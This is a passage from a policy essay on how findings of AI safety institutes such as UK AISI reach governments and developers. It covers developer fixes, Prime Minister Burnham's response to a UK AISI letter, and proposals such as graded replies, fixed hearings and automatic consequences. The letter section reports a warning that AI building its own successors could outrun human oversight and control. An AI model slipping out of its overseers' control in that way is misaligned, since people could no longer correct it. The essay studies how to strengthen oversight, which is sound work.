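Developers have a better record of acting on findings than governments do, at least when they can repair the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixes that followed government tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI's smaller staff may explain the difference, or the companies may have omitted its findings because they were classified.

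Narayan said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the government works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". Nobody has published the figures needed to test this claim: how many flaws UK AISI reported, how many the developer fixed before release, and how serious the unfixed ones were. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that protection varied between companies, so some may have acted on such findings more thoroughly than others.

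A developer also has its own reasons to fix a flaw, since criminals might exploit it or customers might leave. OpenAI's own testers might also have found it a week later. Fixes are therefore weak evidence that developers defer to UK AISI. It hardly matters to the public why a company fixed a security flaw, but the motive matters more when acting on a finding would mean giving up a launch.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. The British government published UK AISI's letter to the Prime Minister the same day. But the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV does not connect the two events, and a company is unlikely to change its development schedule within a day.

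### The letter of 29 November

Prime Minister Burnham's use of a letter from UK AISI is the clearest recent case of a head of government publicly taking up a non-binding finding. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, set out their warning in four pages. Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Parliament's other committees, when he first appeared before it.

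The directors argue that AI companies are using AI to build their next models at an accelerating rate, as quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* and other reports. People may not keep up if AI eventually builds better AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which draws on Politico, adds that signs of the process may appear only after it has begun.

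ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the warning to measurements by UK AISI, which had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

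The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. A minister who wanted to do nothing could easily have quoted those words as a reason to wait, so the wording alone does not explain Burnham's response.

He asked UK AISI to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office listed several other measures:

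- details of new international standards, which UK AISI would publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami;
- an expert-led review of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and a rapid review of every department's defences;
- an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services;
- a National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December;
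- £500 million from the Budget for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The letter cannot have caused all of this. The Budget had already provided the money, the Bill had been in Parliament for a year, and a national plan takes officials longer than ten days to write. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline the week before, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November, a day before the letter was dated.

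The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who wrote that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. According to the Financial Times, the subject had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. He told MPs that he had even needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet.

The letter most plausibly explains why Burnham talked about losing control of AI as well as about hackers. The attack would have justified a review of cyber defences without advice from UK AISI, but it would not on its own have led a Prime Minister to warn MPs about AI that builds its own successors.

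However, Burnham's measures address the attack better than they address the letter. UK AISI found no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques will work for much more capable systems. Burnham responded with the Manchester Compact, new standards and a request that companies be transparent, none of which would let him stop a developer from training such a system. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

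The same warning would probably have achieved less in Washington. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and CAISI could not have published a letter like this without the administration's approval.

### Making a finding harder to ignore

Publication is the easiest way to put pressure on a government, and it works best when somebody, such as an opposition party, a court, an insurer or a newspaper, can use the finding against the minister. It did little for the drugs council because most people who read its finding that khat was fairly harmless had no reason to campaign for it. Publication could do more for an AI institute, since a hospital choosing between two models could use the results.

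A duty to respond makes the government explain itself. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, to lay a progress report before Parliament by 30 June each year. Ministers must lay a reply by 15 October. If they set an emissions limit that differs from the committee's advice, they must also publish their reasons.

In 2019 the duty to respond made ministers answer the UK's Committee on Climate Change on both its emissions target and its policies, but it could not make them spend money. In May the committee advised the government to aim for net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that the legal target in June. In July the committee reported that ministers had fully delivered only one of the 25 main policies it had asked for the year before, and that ten had not seen even partial progress. Most of the cost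 of a target for 2050 falls on later governments, while home insulation and new boilers cost money immediately.

A reply is useful only if it commits someone to a position or an action. A department can write a long reply that lists its existing initiatives and never states whether it accepts the advice. The American accident investigators grade the replies they receive, so anyone can see which ones they consider unacceptable. An AI institute could also grade replies. A minister or developer would have to accept or refuse each finding, give a date for any action and name the person responsible, and the institute would later publish whether the action had been taken.

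Deadlines also need to be shorter for AI than for climate policy. For a model about to be released, the minister could have three working days to say whether the government will act, and two months to give full reasons. The first answer would often be "we are not intervening", but it would show that the minister had seen the finding before the release.

Laying a report before Parliament fixes the date it becomes public and gives MPs something to question ministers about. The Climate Change Committee lays its own reports, so no minister can withhold one. UK AISI depends on ministers' promises. Kyle, as Technology Secretary, wrote that he would "continue to update both Houses" on its work, but this did not bind his successors. Parliament rarely has time to debate the papers laid before it, though, so a hearing is more useful. UK AISI's directors dated their letter the day before Burnham faced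 the Liaison Committee, and the hearing gave him an audience and a reason to have something to announce. A fixed hearing every six months, with the minister and the institute's director appearing together, would make such opportunities less dependent on luck.

Automatic consequences put the most pressure on a government. The narcotics treaty's export stop works this way. The United States used a different version to close military bases, which members of Congress had protected for years because of the jobs in their districts. An independent commission drew up a list of closures, which the President had to accept or reject as a whole. If he accepted it, the list took effect unless Congress voted it down within 45 days. Congress did not vote down any of the lists in the five rounds between 1988 and 2005.

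The commission's findings were still advice, since elected politicians could overrule them, but they now took effect if politicians did nothing. A similar rule could apply to narrow findings about AI. If UK AISI found that a model had crossed a limit set by Parliament, government departments would stop using it after seven days unless a minister publicly overruled the finding. This rule would need no power over foreign developers, and the minister could still keep a model that hospitals depended on.

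Giving the findings automatic effect would also give ministers and developers a much stronger reason to influence them before they are published. A director whom the minister can dismiss at will would then face more pressure, so Parliament should give the director a fixed term first.
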